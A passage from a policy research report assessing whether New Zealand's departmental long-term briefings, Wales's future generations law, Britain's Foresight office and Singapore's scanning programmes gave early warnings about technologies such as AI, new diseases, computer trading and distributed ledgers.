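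The public service union attacked the bill more broadly. In the Public Service Association's *Public Service Act changes ending long term planning diversity and inclusion* (2025), national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons called it "reckless" to tell chief executives not to focus on the long-term public interest. The enacted text partly supports her criticism, because the public service's new statement of purpose does not mention the long term, but chief executives must still advise ministers on the long-term implications of policies.

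A majority of the Governance and Administration Committee backed the change with some reservations. In the committee's report, *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025), the majority agreed that some briefings had overlapped or "provided limited value", but said this was not always so and that the briefings gave parliament and the public important insights. It recommended dropping the consultation on each briefing's subject and keeping the one on the draft. It also wanted DPMC to seek help from other departments, and every department to report its main long-term issues in its annual review before parliament.

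Labour and the Greens dissented. Labour objected to going "from 34 to one" and doubted that departments would write briefings voluntarily. Thirty-four was the number of departments under the duty, but they could share briefings, so the first round produced 19 and the second at least 13. The Greens argued that the change would favour short-term decisions and quoted the Clerk's office on the loss of parliamentary scrutiny.

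The question of whether departments will continue the work voluntarily came up again in March 2026, when the Public Service Commission presented its last briefing, on integrity. RNZ's *MPs put public service integrity under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Public Service Commissioner, Brian Roche, as saying of the work, "We would do it whether we were mandated or not". His colleague Hugo Vitalis told the same hearing that much of the analysis was already part of the commission's regular work, and that public consultation and scrutiny by parliament set the briefings apart. If both are right, the change removes that consultation and scrutiny. Departments could go on studying long-term risks, but the public would hear less about them, and nobody outside government could check afterwards who had warned of what.

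### What the new law requires

The bill passed its third reading on 27 May 2026. The Governor-General signed it on 2 June (Public Service Commission, 2026), and it took effect the next day. The text enacted by the New Zealand Parliament requires the chief executive of DPMC to give a briefing to the prime minister and the Minister for the Public Service at least once in every three-year period beginning on 1 June 2026, so the first is not due until the end of May 2029.

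The chief executive must write the briefing "independently of all Ministers"; the old wording was "independently of Ministers". The stronger phrase matters because DPMC works more closely with the prime minister than any other department. The Act also requires DPMC to issue guidance that supports long-term thinking in other departments and improves their ability to do it. The committee had wanted DPMC to be required to ask those departments for help, but the section on briefings does not require this. Nor does it require the departments to report their own long-term issues.

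A single briefing gives technology fewer chances to be the subject than separate departmental briefings did. A quarter of the departmental briefings were about technology, so if DPMC picks one subject each time and chooses technology in the same proportion, technology will come up about once every twelve years. DPMC could instead survey many risks in one document, as governments do in national risk registers, but each technology would then get only a few pages. The committee recommended that its successor in the next parliament review the arrangement after the first briefing is published.

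## Has Wales's future generations law produced warnings about technology?

Wales's future generations law has produced few warnings about technology, and the most specific one came late. In April 2025 a report by the Future Generations Commissioner named several harms that artificial intelligence might do, but only one of its 50 recommendations concerned AI, and ministers did not say whether they would carry it out. Less than five months later, as part of its ordinary work, the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) debated a committee report devoted entirely to AI. The two trends reports that ministers have published under the law dealt with technology mostly in general terms.

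### The ministers' predictions

Ministers published the first Future Trends Report in May 2017, exactly a year after the previous election. Senedd Research's summary of the report led with population growth, the economy and flooding. The report's only specific warning about technology was on climate engineering, which Welsh public bodies could do almost nothing about.

Technology was more prominent in the second report, published in December 2021. *Future Trends Report* (2021), a statement by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, listed the report's four "megatrends" as population, inequality, the health of the planet, and technology. FDSD, a foundation that promotes democracy and sustainable development, says the report's sources included the Commissioner's own 2020 report and a 2020 study by United Nations economists. The four Welsh megatrends closely match all of the five in the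 UN study except urbanisation, so ministers had probably adopted an international list rather than noticed something new about Wales.

The 2021 report gave technology its own heading, but this did not amount to a warning. Because the report left out implications, it could describe the spread of AI without working out whom it might hurt. The Commissioner later cited it for the point that AI brings both opportunities and challenges, which no event could disprove. The report came out almost a year before ChatGPT, so it missed a chance to give an early warning about software that generates text.

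The third report may correct this. In July 2025 Jane Hutt (2025), the Welsh minister for social justice, promised a 2026 edition that would explore "what the policy implications are for Wales". Her party won only 9% of the seats in May 2026, according to Welsh Labour's *The road back to victory* (2026), so other ministers will probably finish the report. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and the law allows until May 2027. If ministers take until then, Wales will have had no new trends report for nearly four and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

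### Automation in the 2020 report

Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, published the first Future Generations Report in May 2020. She approached automation mainly through education and training. In 2019 her office had published a paper by Calvin Jones, an economist at Cardiff University, arguing that schools had to prepare pupils for a world changed by automation and climate change.

Losing a job to a machine is a harm that can be checked, so this came closer to a warning than most of the 2017 trends report did. But the ordinary policy process had addressed the subject earlier. The Welsh parliament's economy committee reported on automation and AI in August 2018, and in September 2019 Phil Brown, also of Cardiff University, completed a review for ministers on digital innovation and the future of work. The 2020 report came about 21 months after the committee's, so its relative lead is negative.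 Counting from the 2019 paper shortens the delay, but the committee was still first.

### AI in the 2025 report

Derek Walker succeeded Howe as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. His 147-page *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) has one page of findings on AI, in the chapter on the economy, and a short box on AI in healthcare. Walker concluded that the Welsh public sector was "not adequately prepared" to gain from AI or manage its risks. Public bodies had not included AI in their well-being objectives, and nobody was coordinating its use across the public sector.

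The page names three main harms. AI systems can discriminate against disabled people and ethnic minorities, for instance by limiting their access to services. They also raise privacy concerns, and the data centres that run them produce carbon emissions. The point about discrimination is specific enough to count as a warning, because an auditor could check how a council's software treats different groups, but Walker did not estimate how many people it might affect or when. The concern was also already old when Walker's report came out, 29 months after ChatGPT's release. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool because it marked down women's applications.

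Other harms hardly appear. Walker mentioned job security only as something that Wales TUC, the trade union federation, was looking into. In the climate chapter, he cited the World Economic Forum's view that misinformation was the biggest short-term global risk. The forum had linked that danger to AI, but Walker mentioned it only as an obstacle to climate policy. None of the recommendations concerned biotechnology.

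Walker opened the report with a page of conclusions and a page of eleven calls to action. Neither page mentions AI, so a hurried reader would have missed the report's discussion of it. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* covers his warnings on climate change, nature, poverty, ill health and culture, but not AI.

### One recommendation in fifty

| Chapter of the 2025 report | Recommendations | An example |
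|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the Act | 5 | Review the Act |
| Climate and nature | 10 | Make the public sector deforestation-free by 2028 |
| Health | 6 | Halt the rise in obesity within five years |
| Culture and Welsh language | 6 | Introduce a Culture Bill in the next Senedd |
| Economy | 9 | Set up a commission on AI |
| Food | 7 | Extend free school meals to all children up to 16 |
| Budgets | 4 | Ring-fence money for prevention |
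| Long-term thinking | 3 | Appoint a "Futures Champion" in every public body |

The proposed commission would examine AI's effects on public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and set a national direction for using AI responsibly. Two other recommendations relate less directly to technology. One is to promote local renewable energy, and the other is for ministers to identify the skills that public workers will need "in a changing world". Several recommendations have deadlines, but the one on AI does not. It also leaves the commission to decide which dangers matter most.

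In her reply of 17 July 2025, Hutt wrote that AI was creating significant benefits. She listed the government's principles for using it responsibly and pointed to guidance for public employers on human oversight, fair work and protecting jobs. She did not mention the commission, so she neither accepted nor declined the recommendation. She called the reply an initial response and said ministers would consider each recommendation in more detail that autumn.

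The Welsh Government published its AI plan on 18 November, a week after the launch of an AI growth zone in North Wales, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government sets out long-term plan to harness AI for public services* (2025). In the foreword to the *AI Plan for Wales*, the economy secretary, Rebecca Evans, wrote of "extraordinary opportunities" and of challenges to "navigate with care". In its impact assessment, the government described the plan as "high level" and the first of its kind for Wales. The plan partly provided the national direction that Walker had wanted. But ministers also had investors to attract and a Senedd committee to answer, so the plan is only weak evidence that his recommendation had an effect.

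### The Senedd committee's report on AI

The Senedd's economy committee held a short inquiry into AI, and the full chamber debated its report on 24 September 2025. Senedd Research's *What could AI technologies mean for the Welsh economy?* (2025), a briefing available to members two days earlier, covers the possible effects on businesses and workers. In a local newspaper's account of the debate, *Wales at AI crossroads between promise and peril, Senedd warns*, Woods (2025) says the committee was attracted by the economic opportunity but concerned about jobs and the environment.

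Hannah Blythyn, a Labour member of the committee, gave the most specific warning in that account. Citing the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, she told the chamber that administrative jobs, which women mostly hold, would be the most exposed in the first phase of AI. She also passed on trade unions' concern that employers would use AI to monitor and manage workers. The institute had published its analysis in March 2024, about eighteen months before she spoke.

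Evans accepted all eight of the committee's recommendations, in full or in principle. She named bias, misinformation and the effect on jobs as risks. She also welcomed multi-billion-pound investments by Microsoft and Vantage Data Centres and called AI infrastructure a "necessary precondition for our future economy". Walker and the committee had both raised AI's effect on the environment, but their warnings do not seem to have weakened the government's support for building data centres.

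Walker published at most five months before the committee, which gives him a small relative lead, but parts of the ordinary process were already working on AI. He notes in his report that an AI commission for health and social care was created in June 2023, almost two years before he proposed one for public services in general. Its creation shows that health officials were paying attention to AI without Walker's prompting, although it was not itself a warning.

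The committee's work was more specific than Walker's about jobs, since Blythyn could say which ones were at risk and roughly in what order, but Walker named the groups that biased systems might harm and so was more specific about discrimination. Ministers gave the committee the clearer answer, although accepting a recommendation "in principle" may commit a government to very little.

### Was technology part of the Commissioner's job?

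Warning about technology was never the law's main task, though a critic could say that a guardian of future generations should have given more than a page to a technology that may change their lives as much as the climate will. The law sets seven well-being goals, none of them specifically about technology, and requires public bodies to consider the long term. Its results should therefore appear in the plans of councils and health boards, not in forecasts by the Commissioner. Walker's advice to officials, which includes the line "Focus on preparedness, not predictions", fits this view.

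The office is also small. Walker's report lists 27 people, including himself, who handle about 800 requests for advice and assistance a year and support 56 public bodies. The office has three policy leads, whose job titles cover health, climate, the economy, food, culture and long-term thinking, but not technology. Even a good warning from the office might have had little effect, since the UK parliament controls much of the relevant law, including data protection and internet services.

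These are fair reasons not to expect Wales to be the first to warn the world, but they do not fully explain how little the 2025 report contains about technology. Walker pointed out that the seven goals do not include food either, yet he gave it a chapter and seven recommendations and asked ministers to write it into the Act. He could have done the same for technology. If the law's results should appear in the plans of public bodies, Walker's finding that those bodies had not included AI in their objectives counts against the law.

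The office's attention to AI has since grown, though unevenly. Before the May 2026 election, Walker asked the parties to address present and future challenges in their manifestos. The examples in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future generations don't have a vote* were the climate and nature emergencies, health inequalities and economic pressures. Two months after the election, the commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) included a chapter called "AI & the Future". It was only three pages long, but the report gave food only five.

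### Long-term thinking in practice

The Auditor General for Wales, who examines how far public bodies apply the law, published a report on the same day as Walker's. *No time to lose* found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", the BBC reported. The auditors found good examples, but also bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit consideration, and they singled out the health system.

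In his summary of the audit, Walker adds that the Act had become more prominent over ten years but there was still much to do in workforce, property and financial planning. He also wanted public bodies to take account of AI in workforce planning, among other areas, so a more precise warning from him would have gone to organisations that often did not use the Act when planning their staffing.

Walker's team also counted 2,138 steps that public bodies had set themselves under the law, of which 319 (about 15%) committed them to long-term goals. The share was 32% among public services boards, which are local partnerships of councils, health boards and others. Most of the long-term objectives concerned the climate emergency. This suggests that the law helps public bodies plan for a danger that is already widely recognised, which is a different skill from noticing a new one.

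Lack of money and time was the usual obstacle to long-term planning. Many bodies had one-year budgets and did not know whether a post or programme would survive into the next year. Natural Resources Wales and Public Health Wales had staff dedicated to long-term thinking, but most organisations set aside no staff time for it. A 2021 review by Howe's office had found much the same in the Welsh Government, where civil servants were trying to think long term but lacked capacity and had several crises to deal with. Councils that lack the time to plan for expected risks such as floods are unlikely to look for risks from unfamiliar technologies. In March 2025 Walker's office and its partners launched Hwb Dyfodol, a "futures hub" that trains officials in foresight. This may improve their skills, but it does not address the shortage of money.

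The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee reviewed the Act and published *Fit for the Future?* on 16 March 2026. According to *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations Discussion Paper* (2026), by Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, the committee recognised progress but saw a clear need to keep the Act fit for the challenges ahead. His *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter* adds that the committee endorsed involving communities in shaping the country's future. Walker had called for a review of the Act and welcomed the result, so his summaries may be more favourable than the report.

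The committee also heard harsher criticism. At one hearing, recorded in the Senedd's *Y Pwyllgor Cydraddoldeb a Chyfiawnder Cymdeithasol*, the chair opened by asking Howe how effective the Act had been, given the Auditor General's finding. Cwmbran Life, a local news site, reported complaints that the law lacked enforcement power and had a "laughable" budget. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". More power and money would help the Commissioner press public bodies to plan ahead, but would not by themselves make anyone look for dangerous technologies.

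Walker proposed giving the Senedd its own Committee for the Future, modelled on bodies in Finland, Lithuania and elsewhere, in *A Senedd that works for Future Generations*, an article for the Welsh think tank IWA. He intended it to strengthen the existing committees, not replace them. He also pointed out that the Act does not apply to the Senedd. The economy committee, which examined AI in more depth than the Commissioner had, therefore never had to follow the Act's duty to think long term.

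## Did Britain and Singapore do better without a statutory duty?

Britain's Government Office for Science did not clearly do better than the legislated bodies, and Singapore publishes too little for anyone to tell whether it did. The British office gave a sound warning about new diseases in 2006, almost fourteen years before Covid-19. But the health department had issued a similar warning in 2002, and the government still planned for a different kind of pandemic. By the time the office reported on computer trading and on distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchain), officials elsewhere were already working on the main risks.

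### How a Foresight project works

Each year the office asks its contacts in government and outside experts what to study next. Its selection criteria, published on its *Foresight projects* page, include whether a project could inform an upcoming government strategy and whether it could affect an identifiable policy. These are sensible ways to make a report useful, but they favour subjects that ministries are already working on, because a technology that no ministry has noticed will not have a strategy due.

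A department then sponsors the project, so at least one reader of the report has the power to act on it. The environment department, Defra, sponsored the project on infectious diseases, and the Treasury sponsored the one on computer trading.

The diseases project followed the usual steps. It grew out of a brainstorming event in July 2002, chaired by Sir David King, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and formally began in September 2004. The team commissioned reviews of future risks, relevant science, and the social and legal conditions that new technology would face. Disease-control professionals and technical experts used the early results to choose four kinds of detection system to study in detail, and teams from industry and research drew up a roadmap for each. The report came out on 26 April 2006, nearly four years after the first event, with an action plan in which departments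 and other organisations set out what they would do. Later projects took about 12 months, according to the office's blog, *About Foresight*.

Many projects also use scenarios. The computer trading study's team held workshops with people from the industry in London, Singapore and New York in September 2011, and another with senior economists in May 2012. It then combined the results into *Four Scenarios for the Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*.

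After publication, a follow-up team encourages departments to use the findings. The office reviews the project's impact a year later and, for some projects, again after three to five years. These reviews focus on how people used the report and only incidentally on whether it was right. The respondents also have a stake in the result. Joe Brownlie of the Royal Veterinary College, who wrote the later review of the diseases project, drew mainly on questionnaires and interviews with people who had overseen or worked on the project.

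Britain's Government Office for Science has far more staff than the Finnish committee, which has four clerks. *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (National Audit Office, 2017) lists around 60 permanent employees, though many did work other than foresight.

### The 2006 warning about infectious diseases

King's team looked 10 to 25 years ahead. Its summary, *Infectious Diseases* (Office of Science and Innovation, 2006), forecast that new human diseases would keep emerging, mostly from animals, and that travel and trade would help spread them. It listed new pathogens and acute respiratory infections among the eight most important classes of future disease. It also warned that a major epidemic could overwhelm essential services in rich countries, and called for policies flexible enough to cope with a previously unknown disease.

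The report warned about diseases and proposed technology as part of the remedy. Both the warning and the remedy have held up fairly well. To show what better detection might achieve, the team imagined several outbreaks, which it called illustrations, not predictions. In one, bluetongue, a disease of sheep and cattle, reached Britain in 2015. It actually arrived in September 2007, 17 months after the report. In another, a new test saved £230 million in health costs during a 2015 outbreak of SARS, the coronavirus disease that had spread from China in 2003. Covid-19, caused by a close relative of the SARS virus, came five years after that imagined outbreak and was far more expensive. The British government budgeted £37 billion over two years for testing and tracing alone.

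The team also imagined cheap pharmacy devices that would let people test themselves at home for sexually transmitted infections. By April 2021 everyone in England could get free home tests for Covid-19. Another of the four technologies, airport scanners that could detect infected passengers without a swab, was not in routine use when the pandemic began.

In relative lead, King's team was about 51 months behind the health department with its general warning. In January 2002 the Chief Medical Officer for England had published a strategy, *Getting Ahead of the Curve*, that warned of new infectious diseases and proposed a national agency to deal with them. The SARS outbreak came between the two warnings. The project added a joint study of human, animal and plant diseases, which separate agencies had usually handled.

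Ministers did act on the technology. Defra paid for a chip that can test for 1,132 viruses at once, and the Technology Strategy Board, a government body that funds innovation, started a programme worth up to £50 million over five years. According to Brownlie's review, the Government Office for Science's *Detection and Identification of Infectious Diseases*, the project stimulated both, but limited funding had left many of the old barriers to cooperation between departments in place.

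### How the government prepared for the wrong pandemic

The call for flexible policies had much less effect. Before Covid-19, Britain's national risk assessment contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease. Officials assumed in the 2019 version that an influenza pandemic could kill 820,000 people but that an outbreak of any other new disease would kill about 200, and Covid-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

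Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic. In the *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), she concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease identified in 2012. She called its absence from the risk assessment a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment. She also found that planners had neglected the means of stopping a disease, especially a test-and-trace system that could expand quickly. The 2006 project had mainly been about detection.

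Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told Hallett that planning for everything was unreasonable and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair objection to writing a separate plan for every disease, but a weaker one to the 2006 advice to build policies that did not depend on knowing the disease in advance.

The scientists' concern seems to have weakened before it reached ministers. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that researchers had studied many kinds of threat after SARS, but that the 2009 swine flu pandemic revived interest in influenza. By the time the work reached government, he said, "influenza had somehow risen to the top again". He compared this to putting all one's money on the favourite in a large horse race, where the favourite is the most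 likely winner but will probably lose.

Sponsorship may also have mattered. Defra, which deals with animals and plants, sponsored the 2006 project, while the health department was responsible for planning for a human pandemic. The health department didn't ignore the report, and put up to £5 million into the technology programme, but it had less reason to treat the findings as its own.

Data sharing was another missed opportunity. Foresight's one-year review, *Detection and Identification of Infectious Diseases Project*, describes long discussions between departments about the barriers to sharing data. Woolhouse testified that a Scottish project linking health records produced its first results only in June 2020, partly because researchers had not obtained the necessary permissions before the pandemic.

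Two later chief scientific advisers privately identified other faults in the risk assessment. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport recommended that the prime minister approve that year's assessment, but wrote that departments were inconsistent in using it to decide how to prevent emergencies. He raised this twice more with Cabinet Office officials in 2014 and told Hallett that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In July 2019 his successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the method did not properly capture how one risk could make another worse. She agreed to explore the problem, but Covid-19 emerged five months later. Writing to the most powerful people in government made little difference, and the public learned of the advisers' letters only through an inquiry with the power to demand documents.

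### Computer trading, two years after the crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to falling prices and to one another. The Treasury then sponsored a two-year Foresight study that involved 150 experts and looked ahead to 2022. The office published it as *Future of computer trading in financial markets* on 23 October 2012.

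The main finding was that computer trading could make shares easier and cheaper to trade and their prices more accurate, according to a press release reproduced by WiredGov, *Foresight report on computer trading shows benefits to financial markets* (2012). The experts also warned that automated systems could set off self-reinforcing price movements in some circumstances. This is specific enough to count as a warning, but it came more than two years after the crash that is the best-known example. One of the project's papers, *Computer trading*, examined the lessons of that crash. The European Commission had proposed rules for algorithmic trading in October 2011, so the relative lead is about minus twelve months.

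Later events fit both parts of the report. On 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovered most of the loss. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London accidentally entered an enormous order, and share prices across Europe briefly dropped. Such episodes cost some investors money, but none had caused a wider financial crisis by 2022.

The study was more useful as advice on regulation than as an early warning. Its experts supported automatic pauses in trading when prices move sharply and common rules on the smallest permitted price change. They opposed proposals to make traders leave every order open for a minimum time and to make firms notify regulators of their algorithms. The European law that took effect in January 2018 included both measures they supported and left out the minimum time, but it required notification. Britain was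 only one of the governments negotiating that law, so its report deserves only part of the credit. Still, advice on which rules would fail may help a government choosing among several plausible ones more than another warning about the danger.

### Distributed ledgers, from opportunity to risk

Walport published his review of distributed ledgers on 19 January 2016. The official announcement said the technology could "transform the delivery of public services and boost productivity" (quoted in The Living Library, *Distributed ledger technology*, 2016). According to Out-Law News, the review listed possible uses including collecting taxes, delivering benefits, issuing passports and recording land ownership. In *Distributed ledgers* (2016), Walport wrote of the technology's "extraordinary potential".

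In 2016 Britain's work and pensions department backed a small trial of benefit payments using a distributed ledger, and in 2019 the Land Registry used a prototype to transfer ownership of a house. Neither trial led to a national service. At the end of 2025 the British government was still issuing passports, collecting taxes and registering land with conventional databases. Distributed ledgers are designed to let people who do not trust one another keep a shared record, and a single trusted authority runs each of these services, so it has little need for them. New Zealand's business ministry chose the same technology for its briefing several years after the 2016 trial, when much of this experience was already available.

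The review did cover security, privacy and regulation, and the office's summary of *Distributed ledger technology* mentions eight recommendations for reducing risks as well as exploiting opportunities. But in March 2015, ten months before Walport's review, the Treasury had already announced that it would address the most obvious harm by applying money-laundering rules to companies that exchange digital currencies. The rules took effect only in January 2020, nearly five years after the Treasury had identified the risk.

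### Lists of technologies for growth

The office's *Technology and Innovation Futures* reports are the nearest British equivalent to Finland's list of 100 technologies. The first, in November 2010, named 53 technologies that could be important to Britain in the 2020s. The office updated it in 2012 and published a third edition in 2017. The first two were subtitled *UK Growth Opportunities for the 2020s*, so they listed technologies to recommend them rather than to warn about them.

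Some of the listed technologies fared very differently from others. Manufacturers now use 3D printing widely, though few households own a printer. Carbon capture and storage, which removes carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it, did much worse, more because of failures in policy and finance than in the technology. The government cancelled a £1 billion competition for the first plants in November 2015, and ten years later Britain still had no large plant storing the gas underground.

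Ministers wanted such lists, and in January 2013 the science minister, David Willetts, named "eight great technologies" for public investment. Several overlapped with the office's 53, but research councils and the Technology Strategy Board were also advising him, so the overlap does not prove that he followed the office's list. Nobody seems to have scored all 53, but someone could now score those expected in the first half of the 2020s and compare the result with the roughly 70% from Japan and South Korea.

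| Output | Main claim | Relative lead | What happened | Did ministers act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases, April 2006 | New diseases will keep emerging, mostly from animals | About −51 months | Swine flu, MERS and Covid-19 | Yes on detection research, too little on pandemic plans |
| Computer trading, October 2012 | Mostly beneficial, with some risk of sudden instability | About −12 months | Brief crashes, no wider crisis | Partly, through European law |
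| Distributed ledgers, January 2016 | Could transform public services | About −10 months on money laundering | Trials, but no major public service | Yes, with trials |
| Technology and Innovation Futures, from November 2010 | 53 technologies could bring growth | None, since the lists were not warnings | Mixed | Partly, through research funding |

### A system that ministers kept rearranging

Officials outside the office also scanned for risks, and governments repeatedly reorganised their work. In 2010 the Cabinet Office closed its security-focused scanning team, but by April 2013 it had rebuilt much of that capacity. In *Civil servants have built a telescope*, an editorial for civil servants, Ross (2013) treated this as proof that the closure had shown "a remarkable lack of foresight".

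The rebuilding followed a review by Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) says that Day reported at the end of 2012 and the government accepted all his recommendations. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service's central machinery, took charge of a new structure for all departments. A witness later told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that choosing an outsider like Day made sense because professional horizon scanners are the least able to judge how well the work is going.

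That committee reported in 2014 and thought the new structure wasted what the government already had. Its chair, Andrew Miller, called the Foresight unit "an outstanding centre of expertise" in a press notice carried by WiredGov, but said the unit had only a marginal role. The committee blamed the unit's historically weak influence largely on its place in the business department, and wanted it closer to the centre of government.

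Covid-19 casts some doubt on that diagnosis. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was already in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and still missed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic. A central position may help officials draw attention to a warning, but it also exposes them more to the assumptions shared by the rest of government.

The Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning* (2014), the government's reply that July, described merging the two central scanning teams and promised to publish more. That December the government released papers from the programme's first year, including some on emerging technologies. The joint programme has since ended. No law had required it, so ministers and officials could close it without asking parliament, whereas New Zealand's government needed an Act to end its departmental briefings.

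### The 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis

Britain's closest current equivalent to a national long-term briefing is the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 8 July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it, consulting other departments, the devolved nations and outside experts. The government's publication page (2025) describes it as the first dedicated government assessment of medium- and long-term risks. It complements the National Risk Register, which covers sudden emergencies.

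The joint team identified 26 risks under seven themes. Five fall under technology and cyber security, including artificial intelligence and the dominance of a few technology companies. Others concern engineering biology and the growing collection of human biological data. For each risk, the team gathered evidence, explored possible futures using existing scenarios or new workshops, and mapped how the risk might affect others. The mapping addressed one of Vallance's complaints from 2019.

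The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* clearly warns that hostile states might hack health databases for surveillance and that insurers' use of genetic screening might lead to discrimination. But the first warning came after hackers had committed a similar crime in 2023, when they took data on about 6.9 million customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Other passages are almost impossible to contradict, such as the statement that today's leading technology companies "may" keep their advantage while companies from East Asia "could" challenge them.

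In 2016 the office had promoted the use of distributed ledgers in public services, but in this chapter it helped describe how they aid money laundering, fraud and sanctions evasion, while still noting their benefits. The chapter also puts the peak value of decentralised finance, which uses these ledgers to replace banks and brokers, at about $170 million in 2021. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the usual estimates are around $170 billion, and it matters in an assessment of how large a risk has become.

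One of the 26 risks, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no chapter. This encryption prevents anyone except the sender and receiver from reading a message, and it was the subject of a public dispute between the government and technology companies at the time. The list includes the risk with a note that the analysis is "under review", so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

The analysis was slow to appear. In December 2022 the government said it would explore a new way to assess long-term risks, and a year later it promised more detail in 2024. It published the analysis 31 months after the first statement. The government plans another edition before the end of the current parliament, but no statute requires one.

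### Singapore's scenarios and scanning

Singapore's government has practised foresight for longer than any of the legislated bodies. Its defence ministry began experimenting in the late 1980s with scenario planning, a method it borrowed from the oil company Shell. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office, which produced the first two national scenarios in 1997. "Hotel Singapore" described citizens who felt little loyalty to the country, and "A Home Divided" described a society split into groups. Both were mainly about social cohesion, and technology was secondary. Officials have updated the national scenarios every few years, and ministries use them in planning.

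In December 2001, three months after the attacks on the United States, Singapore arrested members of the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah who had planned bombings there. In 2003, SARS infected 238 people in Singapore and killed 33. Scenarios revised every few years were of little use for spotting threats like these, so in 2004 the government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme as part of its national security system. The programme gave analysts software to collect and search large amounts of text, look for patterns and share their findings with other agencies.

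The Centre for Strategic Futures was founded in 2009 to think about issues that no single ministry owned. It developed Scenario Planning Plus, which adds scanning and other tools to traditional scenario planning. Since 2015 it has been part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, and few foresight offices are closer to decision-makers.

### What outsiders can check in Singapore

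The centre has mainly published essays, conference reports and accounts of its methods. The first volume of *Conversations for the Future* covers the government's experience of strategic planning from 1988 to 2011, so it is more useful as a history of the institutions than as a record of warnings about technology. A later series, *Foresight*, collects essays on emerging issues, including technology. These volumes can show when the centre first discussed a technology in public, though not every discussion is a warning. No published study seems to list the technologies in these volumes and follow what became of them.

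Most of the favourable accounts of the system come from people who built it or wanted to copy it. Peter Ho, its best-known advocate, headed the civil service when the centre opened and later became the centre's senior adviser. His explanations of how the system works are valuable, but as its designer he is not the best person to judge how often it was right. In 2014 the American journalist Shane Harris gave a less flattering account. He reported that the scanning programme drew on the ideas of John Poindexter, whose data-mining project the US Congress had stopped over privacy fears.

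Outsiders can at least see that Singapore's government acted early on driverless vehicles. The transport ministry formed a committee on them in 2014, a company began public trials of self-driving taxis in August 2016, and parliament changed the law in 2017 to regulate testing. The transport authorities did the visible work, and these events don't show whether the foresight offices prompted it.

Singapore did less well on cyber security. In 2016 the government announced that it would cut civil servants' work computers off from the internet, which suggests that officials understood the danger. Public hospitals did not do the same until July 2018, after hackers had stolen the personal data of 1.5 million patients.

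Covid-19 allows the most direct comparison with Britain. Singapore had opened a new national centre for infectious diseases in 2019 and began tracing contacts as soon as cases appeared. The most likely explanation for this readiness is its experience of SARS, which Britain had largely escaped. But the preparations had a serious gap in the crowded dormitories for migrant workers, where the virus spread quickly and had infected about 47% of residents by December 2020. In a March 2023 white paper, the government accepted that it could have handled the dormitories better. Outsiders cannot tell whether the scanning programme, set up partly because of SARS, had warned about the dormitories, because they have no access to its reports.

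### Compared with the legislated bodies

The British office had no fixed timetable and could start a project whenever ministers agreed, but none of the three British reports that contained a warning came before the ordinary policy process. The legislated bodies did little better. The Finnish committee published its warning about guns too late, New Zealand's transport ministry wrote its briefing years after its own first plan, and the Welsh Commissioner was only slightly ahead of a Senedd committee on AI. Singapore can probably act on a warning faster than any of them, since its foresight staff work beside the prime minister's policy staff, but it is unknown how early those warnings come.

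How candid officials are depends on their audience. Walport and Vallance were frank in private letters, while the public review of distributed ledgers reads more like an advertisement for the technology. Derek Walker, the Welsh Commissioner, said publicly that Welsh public bodies were unprepared for AI. New Zealand's officials could in principle be just as blunt, but few were, and the "no surprises" rule may have discouraged them. Singapore's officials may well speak freely to ministers in private, since nobody will quote them publicly.

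Closeness to ministers was supposed to be Britain and Singapore's main advantage. It helped the British office get money for research and trials, and a department named on a project had a reason to follow it up. But it did not get the pandemic plans changed, even when the chief scientific adviser wrote to the prime minister. The Finnish committee also has direct access to the prime minister, and its influence on policy is hard to trace too.

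The legislated bodies are much easier to check. New Zealand's law required every briefing to go before parliament, and the Finnish committee publishes its rankings. Britain is harder to check than these two but easier than Singapore. It publishes its Foresight reports and follow-up reviews and has a freedom of information law, but much of its scanning is internal, and it took a public inquiry to reveal what the chief scientific advisers had written. Singapore has no freedom of information law. Outsiders could still test its record if it released its early scans, which are now about twenty years old and probably contain few secrets that still need protecting.

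## Who warned first about general-purpose AI?

Finland's Committee for the Future gave the earliest clear warning of any foresight body whose record can be dated. In spring 2021, about 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it warned that language models would soon be able to hold millions of online conversations with people who could not tell they were talking to a machine. But the model that prompted the warning had been out for almost a year, and its developers had already described most of the dangers. Warnings about AI in general and about severe harm usually came from ordinary policy work before they came from foresight bodies.

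### Two reference events and three kinds of warning

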